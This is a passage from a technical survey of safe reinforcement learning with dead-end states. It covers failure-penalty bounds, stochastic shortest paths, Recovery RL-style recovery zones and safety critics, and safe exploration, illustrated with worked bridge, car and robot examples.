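
Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient penalty for deterministic systems, where the states they call irrecoverable are exactly the dead-ends. In their version of the task, an agent that fails stays in the failure state forever and receives −C at every step.

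Suppose that an action leads to a dead-end or failure, and that the agent can collect at most H more rewards, including the one for that action, before the first −C arrives. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, the agent's return is at most

[ r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which some policy never fails. Even if that policy earns only r_min at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe action therefore beats every doomed one if the first return is below the second, which rearranges to

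C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Thomas and colleagues count H from the irrecoverable state instead of from the action that leads there, so their exponent is one too small. At γ = 0.99 this makes little difference.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives these penalties:

| H | C must exceed | Equivalent single payment on failing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
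| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

H is measured in steps, not seconds, so the minimum C depends on how often the driver makes decisions. A braking car with a top speed of 20 m/s and a deceleration of 8 m/s² hits the wall within 2.5 seconds of entering a dead-end. If the driver makes ten decisions a second, C has to exceed about 0.3. At a hundred decisions a second, with the same car, wall and γ, C has to exceed about 11.

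Adding a constant to every reward before failure lowers the required C by the same amount. When H is 10, a survival bonus of more than 0.11 per step would therefore make a penalty unnecessary. Standard simulated robot tasks often include such a bonus. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their tests so that the rewards would not already encode safety.

### Failing in a learned model

An agent learns nothing from a penalty until it has seen a failure. Thomas and colleagues let most of those failures happen in a learned model. In their method, the engineer supplies a test for failure states but does not have to specify which states are irrecoverable.

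The safety theorem requires a model that predicts a set of possible next states, always including the true one. The agent assumes the worst state in each set, so its value estimates are never too high. If some action still has an estimated value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), the action with the highest estimate is safe. Far from the training data, the sets may have to be so large that no action reaches this threshold, and the theorem no longer applies.

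The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, uses several neural networks to predict the next state and reward. After each real episode, it retrains the networks and recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. It then simulates 10-step runs from states the agent has visited. Ideally these runs would be longer than the longest delay before failure, but nobody knows that delay, and prediction errors build up over longer runs. The algorithm averages over the networks' predictions because assuming the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore, but this means the theorem does not cover the algorithm.

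Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on four simulated robots. Three had to move forward without falling over, and the fourth, a running "cheetah", had to keep its head off the ground. The algorithm's rewards were similar to or higher than those of four model-free safety methods, and it failed far less often. The same model-based method with C = 0 learned about as quickly but failed more often. When Thomas and colleagues set C by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

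### Safe value functions

Massiani and colleagues study when penalizing failure gives exactly the same policy as forbidding it outright. They call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal for it stays in the viability kernel and gets the highest return of any policy that stays there. For deterministic systems with a limit on the time to failure, they prove that some finite penalty is always enough to make the value function safe. Any larger penalty gives the same optimal policies from safe states, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

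The required penalty can still be very large. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 per unit of time while it falls off the near edge. If crossing the shelf takes 5 units and the discounting has a time scale of 1, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 when the fall lasts 1 unit and 295 when it lasts 5. They recommend penalising the earlier of two doomed states, in this case leaving the shelf rather than hitting the floor, but this helps only if someone can already recognise the earlier state as doomed.

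A second example is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If the only reward is for reaching a target point at rest, any positive penalty works. A reward for being near the target at any speed requires a penalty of 111, because a doomed satellite can collect that reward as it passes the target. Penalising speed and thrust instead raises the required penalty to 136, because some safe states then have lower values than doomed ones.

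A safe value function can also identify dead-ends if a threshold separates the values of safe states from those of doomed ones. With the penalties for speed and thrust, the threshold must lie between −4.54 and −4.53. With no task rewards and a penalty of 1, the threshold can be 0, but the highest value of a doomed state is −0.0054 because the discount factor is only 0.6. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees hold for neural networks, whose errors could easily be larger than these gaps.

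### When every policy carries some risk

A larger penalty can do harm when failure cannot be ruled out. Suppose the walker at S can also go home, which ends the run with a reward of 0. If the penalty is between 1.11 and 18, going to the bridge is the best choice. If it is above 18, going home is better, because even the safest crossing has a 1/19 chance of a fall.

In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version of their bound for random transitions. They call an action p-irrecoverable if its lowest achievable probability of failure is at least p, and assume that any such action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. Their formula for C divides by qγ^H − p. But they also say that q cannot exceed p, which makes the divisor negative and reverses the inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty then satisfies their condition. The underlying problem is that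 when one action's risk is slightly below p and another's is slightly above it, a small difference in reward can outweigh the difference in risk. The approach can work only if the risks of acceptable and unacceptable actions differ widely.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound that includes such a gap. The bound is the range of the rewards times the longest expected time any policy takes to finish, divided by a measure of how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. For the bridge with the coin and without the option of going home, this is 3.4/0.3, or about 11.3. A penalty of that size is sufficient, but any penalty above 1.11 is enough here, even though the paper states that any penalty below the bound leads to an unsafe policy.

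Calculating it requires knowing how every policy behaves, so their learning agent instead sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) report in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* that agents trained this way learned safe policies in complex simulated control tasks. But each time the agent learns how bad a doomed state is, its lowest value falls and the penalty grows. A walker who keeps falling would eventually face a penalty above 18 and go home. That is the intended result if safety means the lowest possible risk, even though it means nobody crosses the bridge.

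A penalty also cannot enforce a limit on risk. If the walker may fail at most 10% of the time, the policy that earns the most reward within that limit jumps for the coin 10% of the time. But once failure is penalized instead, the best policy always jumps if the penalty is below 10/9 and never jumps if it is above 10/9. At exactly 10/9, the two actions are worth the same, so any mixture is optimal, including always jumping. Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to argue that penalties alone are unsuitable for tasks that allow some risk.

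### Shortest paths with dead ends

In a stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a cost, and the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost, without discounting. A dead end here is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal, as in AI planning. Suppose each step on the bridge costs 1 and a walker who falls keeps incurring that cost forever. Every policy from S has at least a 1/19 chance of an infinite total cost, so every policy has an infinite expected cost. The expected cost is therefore the same for a careful walker as for one who jumps.

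Kolobov and colleagues point out that the usual criterion still works if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the known starting state. They offer two alternatives for problems where no such policy exists.

The first is a finite penalty D. Simply charging D on entering a dead end has an odd consequence. If a state's only action is expensive and has a small chance of reaching the goal, the state can cost more than a dead end. They therefore let the agent give up anywhere by paying D, so the lowest expected cost J satisfies

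J(s) = min { D, min_a [ c(s, a) + Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

where c(s, a) is the cost of the action. Their example is a fan who has forgotten about a concert in another city until the day itself. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, but missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so a cheap flight with a risky connection makes more sense.

The second alternative is for disasters to which nobody would assign a finite penalty, such as deaths on Mount Everest. The planner first maximises the probability of reaching the goal, then picks, from the policies that achieve this maximum, the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs.

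Kolobov and colleagues state that both methods select the same policies once D is large enough. This holds for the probability of success but not always for cost. Suppose two routes each have a 50% chance of being open. The first costs 3 whether or not it is open, and the second costs 4 if it is open and nothing otherwise. Successful runs cost 3 on the first route and 4 on the second, so the Everest criterion selects the first. Averaged over all runs, the costs are 3 and 2. A finite penalty adds D/2 to both, so the finite-penalty method selects the second route for any D above 4. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* proposes a criterion that, like the Everest criterion, puts the probability of success first, but it then includes the cost of runs that end in dead ends and so selects the second route.

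In tests on 21 planning problems, Kolobov and colleagues found that a dead-end penalty of D = 500 gave policies that were optimal under both of their criteria. They also found that solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times as fast as solving the other version. They know of no principled way to choose D.

### Learning without a model

All these planners need the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning can do without them, but ordinary undiscounted Q-learning may diverge because the estimated cost of a dead end keeps rising. Discounting prevents this but can favour the wrong policy. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 per step forever adds up to only 100 after discounting. A safe road of 200 steps costs 87, while a one-step shortcut with an 80% chance of a permanent dead end costs 80, so the agent takes the shortcut.

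De Mari Pereira and de Barros (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, introduce two algorithms for this setting, Finite-Penalty Q-learning and Dual Dyna-Q. The equation for J above shows how a finite penalty can fit into Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ c + min { D, min_{a′} Q(s′, a′) } − Q(s, a) ]

The limit D stops the estimates from growing indefinitely. Dual Dyna-Q is model-based. Like other Dyna methods, it learns a model from experience and uses it to make extra updates between real steps. In grid navigation and symbolic planning problems, the two algorithms reliably reached the goal at low cost and did significantly better than standard model-free and discounted methods when there were dead ends.

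A large D can make learning slow. On the ledge L, where every action leads back to L at a cost of 1, an estimate that starts at 0 rises by at most 1 per visit. With D = 500, the agent needs at least 500 visits to learn the full cost. Kolobov and colleagues largely avoided this slowdown with heuristics that recognised most dead ends from the description of the planning problem. Without the heuristics, their planner took orders of magnitude longer.

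### Trading risk against cost

Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, object that a planner that puts success first never accepts a lower chance of success to reduce cost, while a penalty controls the balance between the two only indirectly. In their formulation, an operator sets a minimum probability of success and the planner minimises the average cost of successful runs. For example, the planner might have to choose among three routes, each incurring its full cost at the start: one costs 1 and succeeds 50% of the time, another costs 10 and succeeds 95%, and the third costs 100 and succeeds 96%.

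| Criterion | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Penalty D below 2 | give up |
| D between 2 and 20 | cheap route |
| D between 20 and 9,000 | middle route |
| D above 9,000 | expensive route |
| Highest chance of success first | expensive route |
| At least 90% success, then lowest cost of successful runs | middle route 8 times in 9, cheap route once in 9 |

Putting success first means accepting 90 more in cost for one extra percentage point of success. With a 90% minimum, the planner uses all the permitted risk by sending one run in nine along the lower-cost route, which reduces the average cost of a successful run from 10 to about 9.4. Roche and colleagues prove that a mixture of at most two policies is always enough, but that each may have to take account of the cost so far. Because the average includes only successful runs, a planner can lower it by letting a high-cost run fail, provided enough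 others succeed.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also sets a minimum probability of success, but learns its policies by reinforcement learning. In experiments, its method had lower costs and fewer failures than existing methods. However, the condition it uses to certify a policy is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can reject a lower-cost policy that meets the minimum.

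## Why a recovery zone must lie outside the dead-end region

Penalties and limits on risk change what the task policy learns, whereas recovery methods let it pursue its reward and switch to a second policy when danger is near. Several later methods build on the version in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020).

Recovery RL learns a task policy from the task's rewards and a recovery policy trained only to avoid failure. It also learns a safety critic, Q_risk(s, a), which estimates the risk of failure after action a in state s. At each step the task policy proposes an action. The agent takes that action if its estimated risk is at most a threshold ε, and otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action. The recovery zone is the set of state-action pairs with an estimated risk above ε.

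On the small bridge, with exact risks and ε = 10%, this rule allows going from S and walking from B, which each carry a risk of 5.3%. If the task policy proposes jumping or running, the recovery policy goes or walks instead. At C both actions are in the recovery zone, and the recovery policy climbs. The rule doesn't apply to the recovery policy's choices, so the agent can follow that policy even at C, where no policy can meet the security condition.

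After a takeover, the agent records the result as if the task policy's action had caused it. If the task policy proposes jumping from S and the recovery policy acts instead, the agent records a jump that led to B. Without this relabelling, the task policy would never learn what follows from its proposals and might repeat a blocked one forever. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL rarely completed its task without relabelling. But the relabelled records make jumping look safe, so the task policy may be dangerous to use without its recovery policy.

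### Where the switch has to happen

Every policy fails from a dead-end, including the recovery policy, so switching to it there cannot prevent failure. The switch may still reduce the damage. A car 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s will hit it, but braking as hard as possible cuts the impact speed to 9 m/s.

The recovery zone must therefore begin before the dead-end region. A suboptimal recovery policy also fails from some states that are not dead-ends, so the agent must switch to it before entering any of those states either.

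At 20 m/s and a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the car's dead-end region begins 25 metres from the wall. A recovery policy that brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop the car, plus 2 metres if it takes a tenth of a second to respond.

| Distance at the switch | Under the hardest braking, with no delay | Under this recovery policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | hits the wall at 8.9 m/s | hits the wall at 14.8 m/s |
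| 30 m | stops 5 m short | hits the wall at 11.0 m/s |
| 45 m | stops 20 m short | stops 3 m short |

If the switch happens at 30 metres, the car is still outside the dead-end region, but the recovery policy then drives it into that region. At 20 metres from the wall, the car is still moving at 17.9 m/s, and even the hardest braking would need all 20 metres to stop it.

The engineer can fix this by switching earlier or by improving the recovery policy. Switching earlier leaves the task policy less room, but how much less depends on the car's speed. At 5 m/s the same recovery policy needs only 3 metres, so the car can still park close to the wall if it approaches slowly.

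*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds this dependence into its definition of a recoverable state. A state is recoverable if, after the task policy takes one action, a fixed backup policy can bring the system into a known safe set within N steps without breaking a constraint. The car 30 metres away fails this test with the weaker braking, although Thomas and colleagues would not call its state irrecoverable. The backup is a simple linear controller, chosen because its behaviour is easier to verify than that of a neural network. However, the task policy loses access to states from which a better backup could have escaped.

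### Checking actions instead of states

Thananjeyan and colleagues prefer a critic that scores actions to a simpler one that scores only states, because the agent can then replace an unsafe action before it reaches an unsafe state.

In the bridge example, the lowest achievable risk at S is 5.3%, so a critic that evaluates only states, with a 10% threshold, does not trigger recovery there. If the task policy then jumps, the walker lands in D1 half the time, and the recovery policy takes over only during the fall. Such a critic could prevent this only if S were in the recovery zone, but then the recovery policy would override the task policy even when it would have chosen to go.

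For the car, a check on states needs a thicker zone. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and the task policy chooses an action every half second. With the recovery policy described above, the table gives the smallest distance at which each action still leaves enough room to stop the car.

| Action for the next half second | Smallest safe distance |
|---|---|
| accelerate at 4 m/s² | 61.1 m |
| hold the speed | 52.0 m |
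| brake at 5 m/s² | 41.8 m |

A check on states ignores the next action, so it must assume the worst one and take over at 61.1 metres. A check on actions blocks acceleration from that point but lets the task policy hold its speed for another 9 metres, and brake for longer still. If the task policy chooses an action twenty times a second, the gap between the first and last rows shrinks from 19 metres to about 2. Checking actions therefore helps most when a single action can change the situation a lot.

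### How much warning the critic gives

Recovery RL's critic discounts future failures. Its values satisfy

Q_risk(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) γ E[ Q_risk(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ]

where c_t is 1 if s_t is a failure state and 0 otherwise. A failure that is certain to happen in exactly k steps has the value γᵏ, so the critic triggers a takeover only if γᵏ is greater than ε. Even with exact values, the settings that Thananjeyan and colleagues used give only a few steps of warning.

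| Task | γ | ε | Longest warning of certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3 steps |
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 steps |
| Object extraction, with a learned model | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps |

In the navigation and maze tasks, a simulated point has to avoid obstacles and walls. In object extraction, a simulated gripper has to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. If a dead-end in the maze lasted longer than two steps, the rule would let the agent enter it. A higher γ would give more warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far gave so many states high risk estimates that safe and unsafe ones became hard to tell apart. *Bresa* (2025), which uses the same switching rule as a baseline for robots that work in contact with objects, also gives the critic its own discount factor, because risk depends on shorter-term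 effects than the task does.

Recovery RL did well despite the short warnings. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared it with five earlier safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks and measured the ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, its ratio was 3 times as high.

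Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In object extraction, the recovery policy was already active in 95% of violations without a learned model of the dynamics and 98% with one. In the maze, the figures were 83% and 86%. They conclude that the critic had predicted these failures but the recovery policy could not prevent them, and suggest that the robot could call a human at that point. They acknowledge that a critic that reacts too late would produce the same figures. If the robot was already in a dead-end, a human could not have saved it either. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any of the violations, so the critic had failed to predict them.

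*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a designer defines a safe region around a robot's normal standing pose, and an existing recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves it. The method has no safety critic. On the simulated robot Ant, 8.7% of takeovers ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on another robot, HalfCheetah. Some of Ant's takeovers therefore began in states its controller could not reliably handle. Even so, Ant fell 43 times less often during training than under the standard method.

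Daneshmand and colleagues also object to relabelling in algorithms that assume all training data comes from the current policy, because takeovers bias the updates towards the recovery policy's behaviour. Their method excludes the recovery policy's actions from the task policy's gradient but still counts the rewards that follow a takeover.

### Whose risk the critic measures

The size of the zone depends on which policy the critic evaluates. Zhang and colleagues argue that Recovery RL judges safety by the task policy, which is bad at avoiding danger early in training. They compare this to a learner driver who goes off a narrow road several times, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous and never practises on them again. The learner could keep practising with an expert ready to take the wheel.

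An untrained task policy might choose actions at random on the bridge. The table shows the exact risk of each action if the walker then follows either that random policy or the best recovery policy.

| State | Action | Followed by the random task policy | Followed by the best recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | go | 24% | 5.3% |
| | jump | 62% | 53% |
| B | walk | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| | run | 40% | 40% |
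| C | climb | 62% | 53% |
| | wait | 100% | 100% |

With a threshold of 10%, a critic that evaluates the random policy blocks going from S. If the walker can also go home, the recovery policy does so every time, since that carries no risk. The task policy then never reaches B or learns to walk there, so the critic's risk estimate stays at 24%. On a poster about their method, Zhang and colleagues say that an agent cannot correct this kind of bias without violating safety. A critic that evaluates the best recovery policy would let the walker go.

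This account simplifies Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues say they train the critic on the composite policy, which is the task policy together with the recovery policy's interventions, so the critic's estimates account for future rescues. With exact values and the same threshold, its estimate of the risk of going from S would be 5.3%, the same as for a critic of the best recovery policy. Reaching that estimate is difficult because the early estimates come from an untrained task policy and then determine which actions the agent can try.

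Zhang and colleagues call their method DEA-RRL, for dead-ends avoidance and recovery. Its critic evaluates the recovery policy, which learns to minimise the critic's estimates. If training finds the best recovery policy, these estimates equal −Q_D, apart from discounting, so in a deterministic system the recovery zone can extend exactly to the actions that lead into dead-ends. Both the critic and the recovery policy are trained on recorded data and then stay fixed while the task policy learns. This keeps the interventions consistent, but later experience cannot correct a mistake in either part.

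Their first theorem compares the policies that the two critics allow. Let Π_task be the set of policies that take only actions rated below ε by a critic of the task policy, and let Π_rec be the corresponding set for a critic of the best recovery policy. Then

Π_task ⊆ Π_rec

The best recovery policy's risk is never higher than the task policy's. Any action with risk below ε under the task policy's critic therefore also has risk below ε under the recovery policy's critic. The theorem assumes exact values and the same threshold for both critics.

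Papers from late 2026 make the same distinction in their definitions. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) defines a feasible region for each policy and an optimal feasible region for the best policy. *FAITH* (2026) defines the feasible set as the viability kernel. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines feasibility by the current policy, so a state outside its feasible set may be safe under a better policy.

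### A threshold that fails under chance

Zhang and colleagues also derive a threshold, assuming that transitions are deterministic and that failure follows within H steps of entering a dead-end. The discounted risk is then at least γ^(H−1) for a dead-end and at least γ^H for an action that leads into one. An action that leads to a safe state has a risk of 0 under the best recovery policy. Allowing only actions whose risk is below ε = γ^H blocks every action that leads into a dead-end and allows every action that leads to a safe state. Any lower positive threshold does the same if the risk values are exact.

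The guarantee no longer holds when transitions are random. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the threshold is about 0.35. An action with a 30% chance of leading to a dead-end, and no other risk, has a value of at most 0.30, so the rule allows it. An agent that takes three such actions in a row has a 66% chance of reaching a dead-end.

If failure takes the full ten steps, the rule can miss even an action with a 99% chance of leading to a dead-end. Discounting reduces that action's value to 0.99 × 0.349, or about 0.345, which is still below the threshold. The rule would block only an action that was certain to lead to a dead-end.

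Zhang and colleagues recommend a small threshold ε to allow for uncertainty, but their theorem doesn't determine how small it should be. Without discounting, ε would at least have a clear meaning as the highest acceptable probability of failure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an undiscounted value to define the states from which the system can safely reach a target set, and guides training with a discounted value that preserves this set of states.

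Even without discounting, a threshold limits only the risk of taking the next action and then following the recovery policy. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, the task policy proposes an action with a 2% chance of immediate failure, while the recovery policy has an action with no risk. A critic that evaluates the recovery policy assigns each proposal a 2% risk, so a 10% threshold allows them all. The total risk of failure over the 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

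A critic that evaluates the composite policy would include the risks that the task policy will take later. With the same threshold, it would block the task policy until the last five steps, which keeps the total risk at 9.6%. The larger set of allowed policies permits more than three times the risk on this path. Zhang and colleagues describe that set as reducing conservatism "without loss of safety", which is true in their deterministic setting.

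### The Safety Gym tests

Zhang and colleagues tested both methods in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a target without entering hazardous areas. They ended each episode at the first violation. The robots were a simple point robot, a car and the four-legged Doggo.

| Environment | Return: Recovery RL | Return: DEA-RRL | Training violations: Recovery RL | Training violations: DEA-RRL | Test violation rate: Recovery RL | Test violation rate: DEA-RRL |
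|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 311 | 119 | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 92 | 86 | 0% | 1.8% |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 | 22% | 4.8% |

DEA-RRL's clearest advantage over Recovery RL was in PointGoal1, where it earned about twelve times the return with fewer violations in both training and testing. An agent trained without a safety method in that environment earned a return of 12.6 and had 12,375 training violations. In DoggoGoal1, DEA-RRL had more training violations than Recovery RL for almost the same return, but it violated constraints much less often in testing. In CarGoal1, it had fewer training violations but violated constraints about twice as often in testing.

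These figures do not isolate the effect of the critic, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each method to make their safety similar. DEA-RRL also differs in how it learns from recorded data and in keeping the critic fixed. When Zhang and colleagues changed Recovery RL to learn over several steps, as DEA-RRL does, it became much less cautious, though it still intervened often and earned little reward. In another comparison on PointGoal1, the two methods were similarly safe at equal thresholds, and DEA-RRL earned far more reward.

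They also attached each method's pretrained critic and recovery policy to task policies that had learned without any safety method. This compares the recovery zones more cleanly, because the task policy is the same in every column.

| Environment | No recovery: return, violation rate | With Recovery RL | With DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.6, 75% | 5.5, 11.6% | 10.6, 0% |
| CarGoal1 | 16.7, 73% | 0.1, 3.4% | 8.2, 2.8% |
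| DoggoGoal1 | 17.0, 91% | 0.8, 0% | 13.3, 0.2% |

Recovery RL's recovery policy controlled 55% of the steps in PointGoal1 and 99% in DoggoGoal1, compared with 28% and 78% for DEA-RRL. In DoggoGoal1, Recovery RL's zone therefore covered almost every action the task policy proposed, which explains both the perfect safety and the low return. DEA-RRL was less safe than Recovery RL in DynamicEnv, with a violation rate of 3.2% compared with 0.4%, but its return was almost ten times as high.

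### Giving each step a share of the risk

In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli also use a critic of the recovery policy, which they call the backup policy. They argue that Recovery RL's critic can block actions that a good backup would make safe. They name Recovery RL as their closest baseline but leave it out of their tables of numerical results, so the tables cannot show how large the difference is.

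Their method addresses the problem of the 20-step path by giving each step t its own risk limit, ε_t. These limits must sum to at most the total allowed risk, ε. The task policy may take an action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below ε_t. The critic does not discount before failure.

Their theorem states that the total risk stays within ε if the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε and every check is correct. The proof omits the risk that the backup policy takes before the task policy's first action. Suppose the total limit is 10% and the first two steps have limits of 5% each. At the first step, even the backup policy's action has a 9% chance of failure, so the backup policy acts. At the second, the task policy proposes an action with a 4% risk, which the rule allows, and the total risk reaches 12.6%. The total can approach twice the intended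 limit unless the designer deducts the backup policy's initial risk from the limits. The theorem in their earlier paper avoids the problem by assuming that every run starts in a set where the backup policy is safe.

Equal limits can also be too strict. On the 20-step path, a total of 10% gives each step 0.5%, so the rule blocks every action with a 2% risk. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore suggest keeping a running risk budget. Each action's immediate risk is subtracted from the budget, and the remainder is adjusted to account for the agent having survived. On this path, the task policy could then take its preferred action five times, for a total risk of 9.6%.

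The guarantee also depends on knowing the risks. In a small version of Pac-Man with 8,124 states, Goodall and Belardinelli required the agent to avoid the ghost in at least 99% of episodes. A score of 1 means the agent always collected the food.

| How the program obtained the risks | Episodes without a violation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| exact transition probabilities | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| a learned model | 98.4% | 0.063 |
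| a learned critic without a model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

With exact probabilities, the agent met the limit and almost always collected the food. The agent with a learned model came close to the limit but rarely collected the food, while the agent with a learned critic did the opposite. The theorem's requirement that every check be correct is therefore hard to meet even in a fairly small game.

Goodall and Belardinelli also change how the task policy learns from a takeover. They give the blocked action a value of 0 instead of recording it with the backup's result. If all rewards are zero or positive, a blocked action can never look better than an allowed one, so the task policy learns to stop proposing it.

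*SEVI* (2026), a method for training real robots, addresses errors in the critic by widening the recovery zone. Its recovery policy takes over if the estimated risk is high or if the critic is too uncertain about the proposed action. This keeps the robot from relying on a low risk estimate based on too little data, but the recovery policy still has to work in those unfamiliar states. SEVI trains it on rewards based on the critic's risk estimates, so the recovery policy may also be wrong where the critic is.

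## Learning about dead-ends without falling into them

An agent has to fail in order to learn Q_D or a safety critic from its own experience. The secure random walk makes falls rarer, but it would still need about 2,100 falls on the long bridge. An agent that must not fall even once has to get its information from another source.

### A fork without signs

Suppose a walker comes to a fork with two identical-looking paths, one safe and one leading to a hidden drop. In one possible world the left path is fatal, and in another the right path is. The walker has seen the same things in both worlds, so it goes left with the same probability p in both. Its risk of falling is p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so in at least one of them the risk is 50% or more. No learning algorithm can guarantee a lower risk, because the walker has no evidence about which path is fatal until it has chosen.

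In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If a walker could also turn back, always doing so would keep it safe, but it would never reach the other side.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of dead-ends by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or that someone resets it periodically. Some guarantees instead compare the agent's performance with the best it could achieve from its current state. An agent stuck in a dead-end where all actions are equally good performs perfectly by that measure.

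An agent that trains without resets and has a 0.1% risk of entering an irreversible state at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for 10,000 steps. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around a table without resets. As they moved the goals closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf that caught the objects within the arm's reach, no test runs ended this way, although objects left the table just as often.

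### Inferring safety from nearby states

An agent can sometimes judge a state before visiting it, because similar actions in similar states tend to have similar results. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a guarantee. They assume that

d(f(s, a), f(s′, a′)) ≤ L_s d(s, s′) + L_a d(a, a′)

where f gives the next state, d measures distance, and L_s and L_a are constants that the designer supplies. The agent does not know f, but it starts in a set of safe states among which it knows how to move. It counts a new state as safe if some action there is sure to lead back into the safe set, whatever f turns out to be within these limits.

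One of their test problems is a robot jumping along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, gets muddier further out, and traps the robot from 9 onwards. Here L_s is 3 and L_a is 1. Suppose the robot has jumped 3 to the left from position 3 and landed at 0. The same jump from position 4 must land within 3 of 0, which is inside the firm stretch, so 4 is known to be safe before the robot has been there. This jump isn't enough to show that 5 is safe. But if the robot goes to 4 and jumps 4 to the left, it lands at about 0.67. The same jump from 5 must then land between −2.33 and 3.67, so 5 is safe too.

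The agent never enters an unsafe state if the constants are large enough. In the same simulation, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few jumps. The guarantee fails when the constants are too small. With L_s set to 1, for example, the first jump and its mirror image on the left would certify every position on the line as safe, including those where the robot cannot move.

The method also needs deterministic transitions, and Bıyık and colleagues tested it only in one dimension. The agent has to explore the boundary of the safe set, and the number of states on that boundary grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

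An uncertified state is not necessarily a dead-end. Position 5 starts out uncertified only because the robot has too little information. The handrail H on the small bridge would never count as safe, because safety here means being able to return.

Later methods allow for randomness. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider robots such as a rover that may skid on sand. The robot is given the transition probabilities but not which states are unsafe, so it estimates a smooth safety function from the states it has sampled. It enters a state only if it can get there and back without leaving the states that appear safe, wherever it skids. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and depends on how smooth the safety function is.

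Two other papers give bounds on how long such exploration takes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) bounds the time needed to learn unknown dynamics to a chosen accuracy, starting from a known safe set. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of exploration steps. This bound includes the number of states as a factor, so it is more useful for small grids than for large problems.

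### Practising on a lower rope

States can be alike without being close together. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) gives the example of a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings.

In their method the designer supplies the analogy. A function α matches each outcome on the real rope with its counterpart on the practice rope, and a number Δ limits how much the probabilities can differ:

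Σ_{s′} | T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′)) | ≤ Δ

The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, but not which ones lead to dead-ends.

To declare an action safe, the agent must know every outcome the action could have. No amount of practice can rule out an arbitrarily rare outcome, so Roderick and colleagues assume a known minimum τ for every nonzero transition probability. They also assume that, for every step of a route back, the safe set always contains an analogous action whose transition probabilities differ by at most Δ, where Δ ≤ τ/4. Any possible outcome of the untried action then has a probability of at least 3τ/4 under the analogous action, so enough practice with the analogous action will reveal it.

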